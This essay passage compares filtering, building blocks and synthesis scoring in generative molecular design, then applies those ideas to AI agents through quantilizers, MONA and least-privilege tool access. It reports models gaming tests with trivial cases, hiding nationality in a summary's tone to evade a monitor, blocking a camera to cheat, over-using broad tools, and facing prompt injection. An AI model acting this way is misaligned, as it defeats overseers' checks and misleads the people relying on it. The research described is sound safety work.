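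Unlike most recipes, the patterns also include reasons, so an architect can judge whether a pattern applies to her building. But a pattern is much less definite than a recipe, so two architects could use the same patterns and produce very different houses. Alexander supported his patterns with observations and examples rather than controlled comparisons, so his change of method is weak evidence that patterns work better than lists of misfits. Researchers in computer-aided drug design have measured both approaches.

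### Filtering molecules after the search

A drug designer wants a molecule that binds to a particular protein and that chemists can make. There may be more than $10^{60}$ molecules of a suitable size and kind. Programs that assemble molecules freely from atoms can search this space, but they may propose unstable molecules with excellent predicted properties. Chemists often deal with this by applying filters, which discard finished candidates with listed faults.

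In 2019 Renz and colleagues investigated how far such programs exploit errors in the score. Hunter Heidenreich's *An Empirical Critique of Molecular Generation Evaluation* summarises their experiment. For each of three proteins, the researchers split the known active and inactive molecules in half. They trained a model on one half to predict activity and had an optimiser search for molecules that the model rated highly. They also trained two control models that the optimiser never used, one on the same half with a different random seed and one on the other half.

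If the optimiser had found active molecules, all three scores should have risen together. Instead, for all three proteins and all three optimisers tested, the optimised score rose further than either control score. The control score from the other half of the data sometimes stopped rising or fell. Many of the top molecules had reactive groups or long chains that no chemist could make. The optimiser's curse that Smith and Winkler described has the same cause, except that here the optimiser creates new options as it goes.

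To follow Neth's advice to stop and find a better proxy, designers need to notice when optimisation has stopped helping, and the control scores also give them a way to do that. Renz and colleagues recommend stopping when the control scores level off. But the scores can't reveal errors that both halves of the data share, such as a missing family of molecules.

In their other experiment, Renz and colleagues exposed a weak filter in standard benchmarks, which reward novelty by rejecting exact copies of known molecules. They wrote a program that inserts one carbon atom at random into a known molecule. Hunter Heidenreich reports that the program achieved a perfect novelty score, which makes it a literal example of the nearest unblocked strategy.

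In Practical Cheminformatics' *Generative Molecular Design Isn't As Easy As People Make It Look* (2024), the computational chemist Pat Walters shows how much filtering an ordinary project needs. He gave a program called DiffLinker two small molecular fragments that bind to a protein called HSP90 and asked for 1,000 ways of connecting them. These are the numbers he reports:

| Step | Molecules remaining |
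|---|---|
| Generation | 1,000 |
| Removing duplicates | 581, later given as 537 |
| Removing rare rings and troublesome chemical groups | 143 |
| Removing distorted shapes | 88 |

The counts don't quite add up. The check for distorted shapes removed 59 of the 143 molecules, which should have left 84. Walters also found that 144 molecules had rare rings, and 581 minus 144 is 437, so the figure of 537 may be a typing error. The discrepancies don't affect his main point that about nine-tenths of the output was useless.

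DiffLinker learns from known structures and generates similar ones without maximising a score, so the faults Walters found can't come from optimisation. His example shows only how hard it is to write good filters. Some of his filters were too lenient. He accepted any ring that appeared in at least 100 molecules in ChEMBL, a large database of molecules that researchers have tested, and this let through a notoriously reactive ring that appears in 135. Other filters were too strict. One removed 130 molecules for having a group that can break down in acid, although more than 90 marketed drugs contain such groups. Some of the molecules that passed every test still had strained shapes, and he didn't test whether the molecules could be made.

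An optimiser could make the same filters perform worse. If the filters act during the search, the optimiser will favour high-scoring molecules whose faults the filters miss. If they act only at the end, the optimiser can't adapt to them, but there may be no good molecules left to keep.

### What optimisation does to ease of synthesis

Gao and Coley (2020), in *The Synthesizability of Molecules Proposed by Generative Models*, measured how often this happens. They used ASKCOS, a program that works backwards from a molecule to simpler chemicals that a laboratory can buy. They counted a molecule as makeable if ASKCOS found, within a minute, a route of at most nine steps from chemicals that cost no more than 100 dollars a gram.

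They also classified the ways a designer can handle the problem:

| Approach | How it deals with molecules that chemists can't make |
|---|---|
| Virtual screening | Searches a database of molecules that chemists can probably make |
| Standard generation | Ignores the problem |
| Filtering | Discards them after the search |
| Selected training data | Trains the generator on molecules that chemists can make |
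| Simple score | Adds a rough estimate of difficulty to the objective |
| Route planning in the score | Looks for a route to each candidate during the search |
| Building blocks | Allows only purchasable chemicals and known reactions |

Programs that only imitated their training data produced makeable molecules about as often as the data contained them. ASKCOS found synthesis routes for 68 per cent of a sample from ChEMBL and 90 per cent of a sample from MOSES, a more selective collection. When programs optimised a score on the harder benchmark tasks, the starting collection made little difference. Only 30 per cent of their top molecules were makeable if they began with ChEMBL, and 33 per cent if they began with MOSES. On some tasks none of the top 100 were makeable, so filtering out unmakeable molecules would have left nothing.

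The molecules in MOSES reflect a lot of chemical knowledge, including unwritten rules. But a program that learns from good examples and then optimises freely can move away from them, because the examples only influence where its search begins. Building blocks restrict every step of the search.

Gao and Coley also tried multiplying the objective by a simple synthesis score between 0 and 1. One score, which treats rare molecular fragments as a sign of difficulty, raised the share of makeable molecules on the hard tasks from 30 to 80 per cent, and another raised it to 55 per cent. Adding the scores lowered the value on the original objective, by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1 in some tasks. In other tasks, the best makeable molecule improved, because the unrestricted search had produced so few makeable ones. Gao and Coley suggest that designers who need only a few molecules should try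 filtering first, and add the synthesis score if the best molecules that pass the filter are much worse than the ones it removes.

### Joining purchasable chemicals with known reactions

*SynFlowNet* (Cretu, Harris and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that proposes only molecules it can build. It combines purchasable chemicals using 105 types of reaction. It can draw on up to about 220,000 chemicals, although most experiments used 10,000. The system picks a chemical, then a reaction that the chemical's structure permits, then a second chemical if the reaction needs one. It repeats this with the product until it selects a stop action or reaches a maximum length. Every molecule it proposes therefore comes with instructions for making it.

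The most informative comparison was with a model that joined molecular fragments without using reactions, and it showed that restricting the parts was not enough without also restricting how they were joined. Cretu and colleagues took the fragments from the same set of chemicals, so the two systems had similar parts but different joining rules. They checked the molecules with AiZynthFinder, another program that looks for synthesis routes. It found routes for 62 per cent of SynFlowNet's molecules when the maximum length was three, and for 40 per cent when it was four. It found none for the fragment model's molecules, even after Cretu and colleagues added a reward for a good score on the simple synthesis measure that Gao and Coley had used.

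The 62 per cent figure measures how often two imperfect programs agree. SynFlowNet has a route for all of its molecules, and AiZynthFinder relies on its own lists of chemicals and reactions, so the other 38 per cent may still be possible to make. Laboratory results are better evidence. An earlier system called SyntheMol, which joins purchasable chemicals in a single reaction, proposed 70 molecules that its designers ordered from a supplier. *Directly Optimizing for Synthesizability in Generative Molecular Design using Retrosynthesis Models* (Guo and Schwaller, 2024) reports that the supplier made 58 of them, or 83 per cent.

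That is close to the 85 per cent that Gao and Coley had expected for molecules that need one reaction. They also warned that longer routes are more likely to fail. If each step works 85 per cent of the time and the steps are independent, a three-step route works only 61 per cent of the time. A recipe is a much more reliable way to get a dish than a reaction rule is to get a molecule, because somebody has already cooked the dish, while the rule extends a known reaction to chemicals it may never have been tried on.

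The choice of parts also determines what the system cannot find. Cretu and colleagues asked SynFlowNet to rediscover two existing drugs. On a similarity scale where 1 is an exact match, it reached 0.90 for aripiprazole but only 0.48 for celecoxib. Separate software confirmed that SynFlowNet's chemicals could produce aripiprazole but not celecoxib. In another test, they chose chemicals that resembled fragments known to bind to a coronavirus protein. The resulting molecules had better predicted binding than those made from randomly selected chemicals, so a list of parts can contain knowledge about what a molecule is for as well as how to make it.

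### Cost and coverage

Some molecules that chemists can make are too expensive to be worth making. Gaiński, Boussif and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable and Cost-Efficient de Novo Template-Based Molecular Generation*, present a system called SCENT that estimates the cost of each route and favours cheaper ones. It updates the estimate after every reaction:

$$\text{new cost} = \frac{\text{cost so far} + \text{price of the added chemicals}}{\text{yield}}$$

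The yield is the expected share of the ingredients that ends up as the product. Suppose a first reaction combines chemicals worth 10 and 20 dollars with a yield of 50 per cent. The product then costs 60 dollars. If a second reaction adds another 20 dollars' worth with a yield of 80 per cent, the total is 100 dollars. Gaiński and colleagues tested the system with three libraries of parts:

| Library | Estimated cost without guidance | Estimated cost with guidance | Distinct high-scoring molecules without guidance | Distinct high-scoring molecules with guidance |
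|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, selected for quick synthesis | 37 | 24 | 510 | 478 |
| 64,000 chemicals | 1,463 | 1,163 | 9,310 | 17,705 |
| 128,000 chemicals | 1,678 | 1,267 | 7,171 | 12,375 |

Guidance reduced the cost by 21 to 36 per cent. With the larger libraries it also led to more good molecules, apparently because it directed the search to a manageable subset of the chemicals. The choice of library made a much bigger difference to cost. Without guidance, molecules from the small library cost about a fortieth as much as those from the library of 64,000, and their average predicted quality was about the same. The two libraries also came with different reactions, so the chemicals may not explain the whole difference. But the small library produced only about one-eighteenth as many distinct high-scoring molecules.

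Restricting a search might be expected to produce worse molecules, because the best candidate in a subset can't be better than the best in the full set. Lee, Kreis and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Rethinking Molecule Synthesizability with Chain-of-Reaction*, using a system called ReaSyn. Given any molecule, including one that nobody can make, ReaSyn looks for a similar one that can be made from about 211,000 purchasable chemicals using 115 types of reaction. It can therefore be combined with an unrestricted optimiser, replacing each new candidate with a similar molecule that has a known sequence of reactions for making it.

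On 13 benchmark tasks, the unrestricted optimiser averaged 0.633 and the combination with ReaSyn averaged 0.638. The combination did better on ten tasks and worse on three. It lost most on a task based on the diabetes drug sitagliptin, where it scored 0.342 and the unrestricted optimiser scored 0.524. The restriction probably didn't cause the small average gain, because ReaSyn also guides its search with a model that predicts the target property, and without that model the average fell to 0.619. Judging by these results, the restriction usually lowers scores only a little, and a better search can make up for it, but on some tasks it lowers them a lot.

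ReaSyn also shows that a system may fail to find molecules that can be built from its parts. Lee and colleagues gave it molecules to reproduce exactly. It succeeded with 77 per cent of those from a supplier's catalogue of molecules that are easy to make. When they added chemicals that were not in ReaSyn's training data and tested it on molecules built from them, it succeeded with only 41 per cent, although it had the chemicals and reactions needed to build them all. It succeeded with 22 per cent of molecules from ChEMBL, but many of those may need chemicals or reactions that ReaSyn doesn't have.

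### Putting synthesis into the score

Guo and Schwaller defend the opposite approach. They argue that designers who judge molecules by whether a route-planning program can find a route should put that program into the objective. Earlier researchers had mostly avoided this because such programs are slow and optimisers needed hundreds of thousands of evaluations. Guo and Schwaller used an optimiser called Saturn, which needs far fewer. It builds molecules freely, and its score combines predicted binding strength with whether the route-planning program AiZynthFinder finds a route. One version also includes two further measures of quality.

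They compared it with results that other researchers had published for SyntheMol and for RGFN, a system that builds molecules from reactions in much the same way as SynFlowNet:

| System | Candidates evaluated | Share with a route | Drug-likeness (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RGFN | 400,000 | 65% | 0.23 |
| SyntheMol | About 100,000 | 56% | 0.45 |
| Saturn, binding and route | 1,000 | 84% | 0.36 |
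| Saturn, all four measures | 1,000 | 91% | 0.70 |

Guo and Schwaller warn that the systems weren't compared on equal terms. Saturn had already been trained on existing molecules, many of which chemists can make. RGFN and SyntheMol optimised only binding, whereas Saturn optimised the measure used in the table to evaluate all the systems. Saturn also found very few molecules with strong predicted binding, on average 49 distinct ones when it optimised two measures and four when it optimised all of them. The route figures for the other systems cover their best 100 molecules.

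In another experiment, Guo and Schwaller trained Saturn only on molecules for which AiZynthFinder had found no route. It still learned within 1,000 evaluations to produce molecules with routes, so its success doesn't depend entirely on good examples.

Gaiński and colleagues consider synthesis scores fundamentally unreliable, and their evidence is convincing for simple scores. They rewarded a fragment-based model for the simple score that Gao and Coley had found most effective. The model achieved the best average on that score of all the models they compared, but AiZynthFinder found few routes for its molecules, so the score had become a poor proxy under optimisation. The objection is weaker against Guo and Schwaller, whose objective uses the route-planning program itself. An optimiser could still exploit that program's mistakes, and Guo and Schwaller don't claim that its routes would work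 in a laboratory.

Later work by Guo, Sabanza-Gil and colleagues (2025), *Generative Molecular Design with Steerable and Granular Synthesizability Control*, includes laboratory tests. Their method lets the designer name the reactions and chemicals that a route may use. A molecule gets a synthesis reward of 1 if its predicted route obeys these choices and 0 if it doesn't. For a protein called BRD4, they allowed only two reliable types of reaction and about 180,000 chemicals that a supplier could deliver within two days. They generated about 225,000 molecules, filtered them by price, novelty, number of steps and several other properties, and chose six. Chemists made all six, after reversing the order of the steps in the two-step routes.

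For a second protein, Wee1, they rewarded molecules in a supplier's virtual catalogue of 142 billion. They generated about 320,000 molecules and selected 72. Chemists made 60 of these, or 83 per cent, the same success rate as SyntheMol's. Six out of six is a higher rate, but it is compatible with a true rate as low as 54 per cent, so the laboratory results don't show that either approach produces molecules that are easier to make.

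The two approaches are more alike than the dispute suggests, because both specify the parts. A route-planning program contains a list of purchasable chemicals and information about reactions, so including it in the score also specifies the parts. Guo and Schwaller point out that anyone could in principle add RGFN's chemicals and reactions to such a program. The disagreement is about whether to restrict construction to the specified parts or to check for compliance afterwards and reward it.

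A system that builds molecules from parts evaluates only molecules that have a synthesis route. A system that scores routes can accept a new list of reactions without retraining, and Guo and colleagues report that, in their own benchmarks, theirs found more good molecules than several parts-based systems. But if the permitted reactions are unusual, almost every early candidate gets a synthesis reward of zero, and the optimiser has little to learn from.

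Neither choice corrects the rest of the objective. The predicted binding score tends to favour large, greasy molecules that would make poor drugs. RGFN's best molecules had low drug-likeness even though all came from known reactions. Guo and Schwaller suspect that Saturn's best molecules also exploited the binding score when the objective omitted drug-likeness. In laboratory tests, two of the six BRD4 molecules and one of the 60 Wee1 molecules bound to their targets, but all three bound weakly enough that chemists would treat them as starting points for further work.

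## What building blocks leave unsolved, and their use with AI agents

A molecule that chemists can make may still be a poor drug, and building blocks leave similar gaps elsewhere. For example, an online shop might use an AI agent to handle complaints, with tools to refund an order, send a replacement and reply to the customer. The shop's staff do all three every day, so each action is acceptable by itself.

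### Four limits in one shop

Acceptable parts can combine into an unacceptable whole. If a customer's 60-dollar parcel goes missing, a refund and a replacement are both normal responses, but if the agent sends both, she gets the goods for free. A rule against doing both would fix this case, but a business with 40 tools has 780 pairs of tools and 9,880 sets of three, and nobody is likely to examine them all. For instance, a tool that reads customer records and a tool that sends emails are both useful, but an agent with both can leak the records. Iyer and Suresh Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, assign a risk level to each tool and acknowledge that this misses tools that are dangerous only in combination. Menu planners have the same problem with salt, since nine reasonable dishes can together contain too much for one day, so they also limit the total.

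The best solution may also need a building block that is missing. Suppose a customer has moved house and her parcel is on its way to the old address. Redirecting it would cost the shop five dollars, but the agent has no tool for that. It can refund 60 dollars, which leaves her without the goods, or send a replacement that costs the shop 40. Similarly, SynFlowNet couldn't produce celecoxib with its chemicals and reactions. The shop can add a redirection tool once somebody notices the need for one, which will happen sooner if the agent can pass difficult cases to a person.

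If the objective is wrong, the optimiser will still choose the allowed combination that scores best, however bad it is. Suppose the shop scores its agent by customers' ratings. The agent receives 1,000 complaints a day about 60-dollar orders, and 300 of them deserve a refund. It gets the best ratings by refunding everybody, which costs 60,000 dollars a day instead of 18,000. The refund tool limits the loss if it can't refund the same order twice. In an open-ended search, by contrast, people may not know how bad the worst allowed answer is.

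Finally, a part can be so general that it restricts nothing. The tool "refund this order" takes only an order number, so with ten open orders the agent can choose among $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ sets of refunds, the most expensive being all ten. Suppose the shop then adds a tool that runs any program on its systems, so that the agent can handle unusual cases. There are about $10^{198}$ ways to write 100 characters on an ordinary keyboard. Most are not working programs, but some would refund every order the shop has ever taken, delete the customer database or post it online. The narrow tools no longer limit the agent, because a program can do everything they do and more.

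How general a tool is depends on what it can access. The same tool could do little harm to the shop on a computer with no customer data and no network connection. A refund tool that lets the agent choose the amount and the bank account is much more general than its name suggests.

### Approved categories of strategy

Yudkowsky's answer to nearest unblocked strategies resembles building blocks. He suggests that an AI system should work within categories of strategies and goals that people have actively approved, rather than choose from everything it can think of outside a list of banned categories. The difference matters most when the system becomes more capable and finds options that nobody foresaw, because a list of bans permits these by default. In his story about the happiness-maximising system, the ban on existing drugs did not cover a newly invented one, which no list of approved drugs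 would have included.

The hard part is to define the categories. A list of exact actions would be safe but almost useless, because every new situation differs a little from the old ones. The system therefore has to generalise from examples, and it may generalise too far. Yudkowsky illustrates this with numbers. Suppose people tell a system that 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to a category and that a few even numbers don't. Several rules fit:

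| Possible rule | How many numbers it allows |
|---|---|
| Odd numbers | Infinitely many |
| Odd numbers from 3 to 19 | 9 |
| Prime numbers from 3 to 19 | 7 |
| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | 4 |

A system that looks for the simplest rule will choose odd numbers, which also allows −1 and $9^{999}$. Yudkowsky wants a rule that is still fairly simple but allows as few cases as possible, such as the odd numbers from 3 to 19. He calls such a category conservative.

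His practical example is a system that must make a burrito that is safe to eat, after seeing five burritos and five other things. If it learns the simplest rule, people may have to show it a burrito poisoned with botulinum toxin, then one with ricin, then one with radioactive iodine. If it learns a conservative rule instead, it would stay close to the five good burritos, none of which is poisonous, so nobody would need to list the poisons. Like the recipe for porridge, the examples contain constraints that nobody has written down.

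Yudkowsky would apply the same idea to methods. People normally make burritos by buying ingredients and cooking them, not by assembling them with microscopic machines. A system could avoid such unusual steps or ask the user about them first.

Examples can mislead, however. *The radioactive burrito and learning from positive examples* describes a system that learns what counts as a burrito from approved examples made after a burst of cosmic rays raised the radiation level of all food. The system learns that burritos are slightly radioactive, so when the radiation fades, no burrito it can make fits the category it learned. A system with more options could also accept something dangerous. If some of the approved burritos contained scraps of tin foil, the category would allow some metal, and the system might accept a burrito full of tiny metal machines.

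Yudkowsky recognises that a powerful optimiser would also look for extreme cases within the approved category, so the definition of "conservative" must have no loopholes. His proposal requires people to draw a boundary around good strategies instead of listing bad ones. This is probably easier when they have many good examples and the new cases resemble them. The proposal helps much less with a task that nobody has done before.

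### Prescribing actions or paying for results

The narrowest approved category is a fixed procedure. Some people argue that developers should use fixed procedures much more often, because running an optimiser is like paying workers for results. In both cases, somebody chooses a measure and leaves the method open, so people may breed cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. The economist Robin Hanson observes that paying for results works better when the payer can measure what she wants soon and accurately, and is less useful when she can watch the workers closely and knows what they should be doing.

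By this argument, anyone who knows what a delegate should do and can supervise the delegate should prescribe its actions. Emergency medicine largely works this way. Anne Dantzig did something similar when she replaced the computer's menus with a diet of her own.

The argument leaves room for optimisation when people understand the search procedure, the measure and the set of candidates well enough. For example, a statistician who fits a straight line to data points $(x_i, y_i)$ solves

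$$\text{minimise } \sum_i (y_i - a - b x_i)^2 \quad \text{over all numbers } a \text{ and } b$$

When someone fits a straight line to data, every candidate is just a pair of numbers, and she can calculate exactly how well each one fits. She could pay strangers to submit lines, because a single honest entry with the best line would be enough. But developers who search over neural networks can't show that every candidate is safe, because some kinds of network can carry out any program.

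This is convincing for routine work such as refunds. But people often use optimisers because they don't know what to do. Nobody could write out the steps that lead to a new drug, for example. Many tasks fall between these two cases, because people know roughly which actions are sensible but not which is best.

### Quantilizers

In 2016 the AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed a method for such tasks, called a quantilizer. It starts from a trusted distribution $D$, for example the probabilities that an experienced clerk would take each action. The quantilizer ranks the actions by the written objective, keeps the best-scoring fraction $q$ of the distribution and picks from it at random, in proportion to the original probabilities. With $q = 1$ it imitates the clerk. As $q$ approaches zero, it becomes an ordinary optimiser over the actions the clerk might take.

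The point of the random choice is that it limits harm even if the objective is badly wrong. Let $Q(a)$ be the probability that the quantilizer takes action $a$. Discarding the rest of the distribution makes each remaining action $1/q$ times as likely as before, or a little less if the action lies on the boundary. Discarded actions have probability zero. For every action, therefore,

$$Q(a) \le \frac{D(a)}{q}$$

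Now let $c(a)$ be the harm that action $a$ causes. Nobody has to know or write down this function, but harm can't be negative. Multiplying both sides by $c(a)$ and adding up over all actions gives

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,c(a)$$

The expected harm is at most $1/q$ times that of the trusted distribution.

Suppose the clerk's decisions cause five cents' worth of harm on average. With $q = 0.01$, the quantilizer's decisions cause at most five dollars' worth on average. If the clerk takes a disastrous action once in a million decisions, the quantilizer takes it at most once in 10,000. If the scores are normally distributed, the quantilizer's actions score on average 2.67 standard deviations above the clerk's average. Lowering $q$ to 0.001 raises that figure only to 3.37 and makes the limit on harm ten times as high.

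A simple alternative is to draw 100 actions from the distribution and take the one with the highest score. No action becomes more than 100 times as likely as before, so the same limit applies.

If we know only the trusted distribution's expected harm, no method can guarantee the quantilizer's limit on expected harm and also achieve a higher average score. A method that made some action more than $1/q$ times as likely as under the trusted distribution would break the limit if all the harm came from that action. Among methods that stay within this ratio, the quantilizer scores highest because it gives the best-scoring actions as much probability as the limit allows.

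The limit is also stricter than the KL penalty that Kwa and colleagues studied. Under that penalty, an extremely rare answer may still become many thousands of times more likely.

The bound is useless when the trusted distribution is not safe enough. If one per cent of the clerk's decisions are disastrous, a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ will choose a disaster every time if those decisions score highest. The bound also means little when the possible harm is enormous. A one-in-a-billion chance of killing a billion people is one expected death per decision, and the quantilizer may raise this to 100. *When to use quantilization* calls it unrealistic to assume a limit on harm for AI systems in general. On open-ended tasks, even ordinary actions can have complicated consequences much later.

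Repeated decisions weaken the guarantee too. If a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ makes three decisions in a row, a particular sequence can become $100^3$, or a million, times as likely, so a sequence that the clerk would follow once in a million attempts could become certain. If the task needs an action that the clerk would almost never take, the quantilizer will almost never take it either.

It is also unclear how developers would build a quantilizer. In a discussion on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, one participant called training one an open problem. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) objects that the fraction and the distribution are hard to choose, and proposes rewarding an AI system for steps that an overseer approves of.

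### Approval of each step

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for the rewards that follow it. A system may therefore learn a trick that takes several steps, such as disabling a sensor now in order to cheat later. MONA, which stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, removes this credit. Let $r_i$ be the immediate reward for the action at step $i$, and let $r_i^A$ be an overseer's approval, which reflects how useful the overseer expects the action to be later. With discount factor $\gamma$, the two methods train the action at step $i$ to maximise

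$$\text{ordinary: } r_i + \gamma r_{i+1} + \gamma^2 r_{i+2} + \dots \qquad\qquad \text{MONA: } r_i + r_i^A$$

Under MONA, a system gets no reward for preparing a trick unless the preparation itself looks useful to the overseer. This holds even if the overseer doesn't recognise the trick. The method resembles building blocks in that the trained system's plans consist of steps that somebody judged worthwhile.

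Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested MONA in three small environments. In the first, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. Another model checked that the tests were correct, but not that they covered the problem. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write one trivial test ten times. For a sorting problem, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged. With MONA, the model got lower scores in training but did better on tests the researchers had kept back.

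In another environment, a model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided from the summary alone. The researchers had invented the data so that nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while income minus expenses predicted it 70 per cent of the time. With one point for a match and minus one for a mismatch, a model that ignored nationality could average at most

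$$0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times (-1) = 0.4$$

The ordinarily trained model scored higher than this, even though a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. It had learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers changed the nationality on the applications, its performance fell sharply. The MONA model scored roughly 0.4, and the change did not affect its performance.

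The last environment, Camera Dropbox, is a gridworld in which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then score with both. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, confirmed the original result from the published data, then tried approval from a simple trained classifier:

| Training method | Cheated | Behaved as intended |
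|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval | 0% | 11.9% |

The ideal approval came from a policy that already performed the task as intended, which developers wouldn't have for a new task. Farquhar and colleagues found that fairly inaccurate approval could also work if the system optimised over a few more steps. Heath's result with learned approval is only a pilot. It used at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and mostly one run of each version. Heath also points out that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat.

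MONA doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. In the programming environment, the model could still write a program that recognises the tests and returns the expected answers. Developers therefore have to choose steps small enough for the overseer to judge, just as a shop has to choose tools whose effects it understands.

The approval must also not depend on what happens after the step. In one version of the loan test, the researchers gave each summary to a frozen model and used the success of that model's decision as the approval. This again rewarded the trained model for results, and it again learned to convey nationality through tone.

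Farquhar and colleagues prove that a perfectly trained MONA system earns at least as much reward as an expert if the approval correctly reflects how well that expert would do after each step. But performance suffers because the system will not learn good plans whose value the overseer can't foresee. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 by the Go program AlphaGo in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players first thought the move was a blunder and only later called it brilliant, so an overseer would probably not have approved it.

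For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, which they thought developers could still monitor and patch. Patching works only if people notice the bad behaviour, correct it without breaking the system, and replace the running system with the new version before the behaviour causes serious harm. They doubt these conditions will still hold as systems become more capable.

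### Restricted tools for AI agents

Several AI agents acted outside their assigned scope in 2026. One way to prevent this is least privilege, a long-established principle of computer security. It gives each part of a system only the authority that its current task needs. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes five levels at which developers can apply it. In the invented shop, they might look like this:

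| What the shop restricts | Example |
|---|---|
| Tools | The agent sees the refund tool but not a tool for running programs |
| Calls | It can use the refund tool only after a customer asks for a refund |
| Arguments | It can refund only that customer's order, and no more than she paid |
| Data | The tool's reply leaves out her card number |
| Delegation | A helper agent gets only the authority its own task needs |

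Restricting the arguments of a general payment tool limits it to refunding a particular order. The rule on delegation covers loopholes like the one Armstrong found, in which an agent escapes a penalty by building a helper.

Agents that choose their own tools often use more authority than they need. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models in 544 simulated scenarios. Each scenario had three narrow tools and three broader ones, and any of the six could do the task. To check a calendar, for example, an agent could use a tool that only reads calendars or one that also opens emails and files. Six of the models used a broader tool in more than 30 per cent of scenarios while a narrow one was still available. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, had the highest rate, at 64.9 per cent. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10 per cent.

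Yang and colleagues also made the narrow tools fail temporarily, with connection errors unrelated to authority. GPT-5.2 went straight to a broader tool in only five scenarios. It switched to a broader tool in 13 scenarios after trying one narrow tool, and in 35 after trying two. Trying something different after two failures is ordinary problem-solving, so an agent's restraint in a test where the tools work is a poor guide to what it will do when they fail. Instructions in the prompt were of limited help once tools began to fail.

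Developers can instead hide the broader tools. Under the method of Iyer and Suresh Babu, an agent sees a risky tool only when its task requires that tool and the system has a trusted record of permission. An agent summarising an email therefore has no tool to forward or delete it. This matters because the email may contain prompt injection, which is instructions an attacker has written to mislead the agent.

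The method also looks for the safest route to the goal. It scores each plan by adding the number of steps to $\lambda$ times the total risk of the tools used, where each tool has a risk of 0, 1 or 4, and picks the plan with the lowest score. With the default $\lambda = 2$, a one-step plan that uses a high-risk tool scores $1 + 2 \times 4 = 9$, so the method would instead choose a plan of up to eight steps whose tools all have a risk of 0. The method treats risk as a penalty, unlike the requirement for permission, which is a constraint.

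Iyer and Suresh Babu report that, on their own benchmark, the method stopped every injected attempt to use a high-risk tool that it targeted. Agents still completed the tasks that properly required such tools. Tests with seven language models showed the same pattern. The method failed when the injected text could forge the record of permission. It also can't stop an agent from misusing a tool once it has permission, or from supplying the wrong recipient or amount.

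Training can reduce the need for such restrictions. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) describes training a small model on 1,500 tasks, using a score that took unnecessary authority into account. On 500 new tasks, the share of attempts that succeeded safely rose from 64.36 to 98.48 per cent, while errors involving excess authority fell from 4.56 to 0.79 per cent. That fall is much smaller than the rise in safe success, so most of the improvement probably came from doing the tasks correctly. The 98.48 per cent figure comes from one selected training run. The paper concludes that this training adds a useful layer of control but doesn't replace permission checks or sandboxes (sealed environments for running programs).

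Direct comparisons between agents with fixed workflows and agents with general tools seem to be rare, especially ones that measure both success and unwanted actions. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* notes that researchers have no agreed way to evaluate least privilege. It recommends counting false denials, delays and the burden on users as well as the attacks prevented. For example, a shop that refused every refund would stop all the improper ones, but it would also deny refunds to customers who were owed them.

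Restricted tools suit the shop because a few actions cover nearly all its complaints. They are harder to design for an agent that uses a computer freely. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of preventing such an agent from permanently deleting files, and warn that there are usually many ways to achieve the same result. An agent without a delete command might overwrite a file with blanks. A programming agent has to write and run programs, so its developers can't remove that ability and can only limit which files, accounts and networks the programs can reach.
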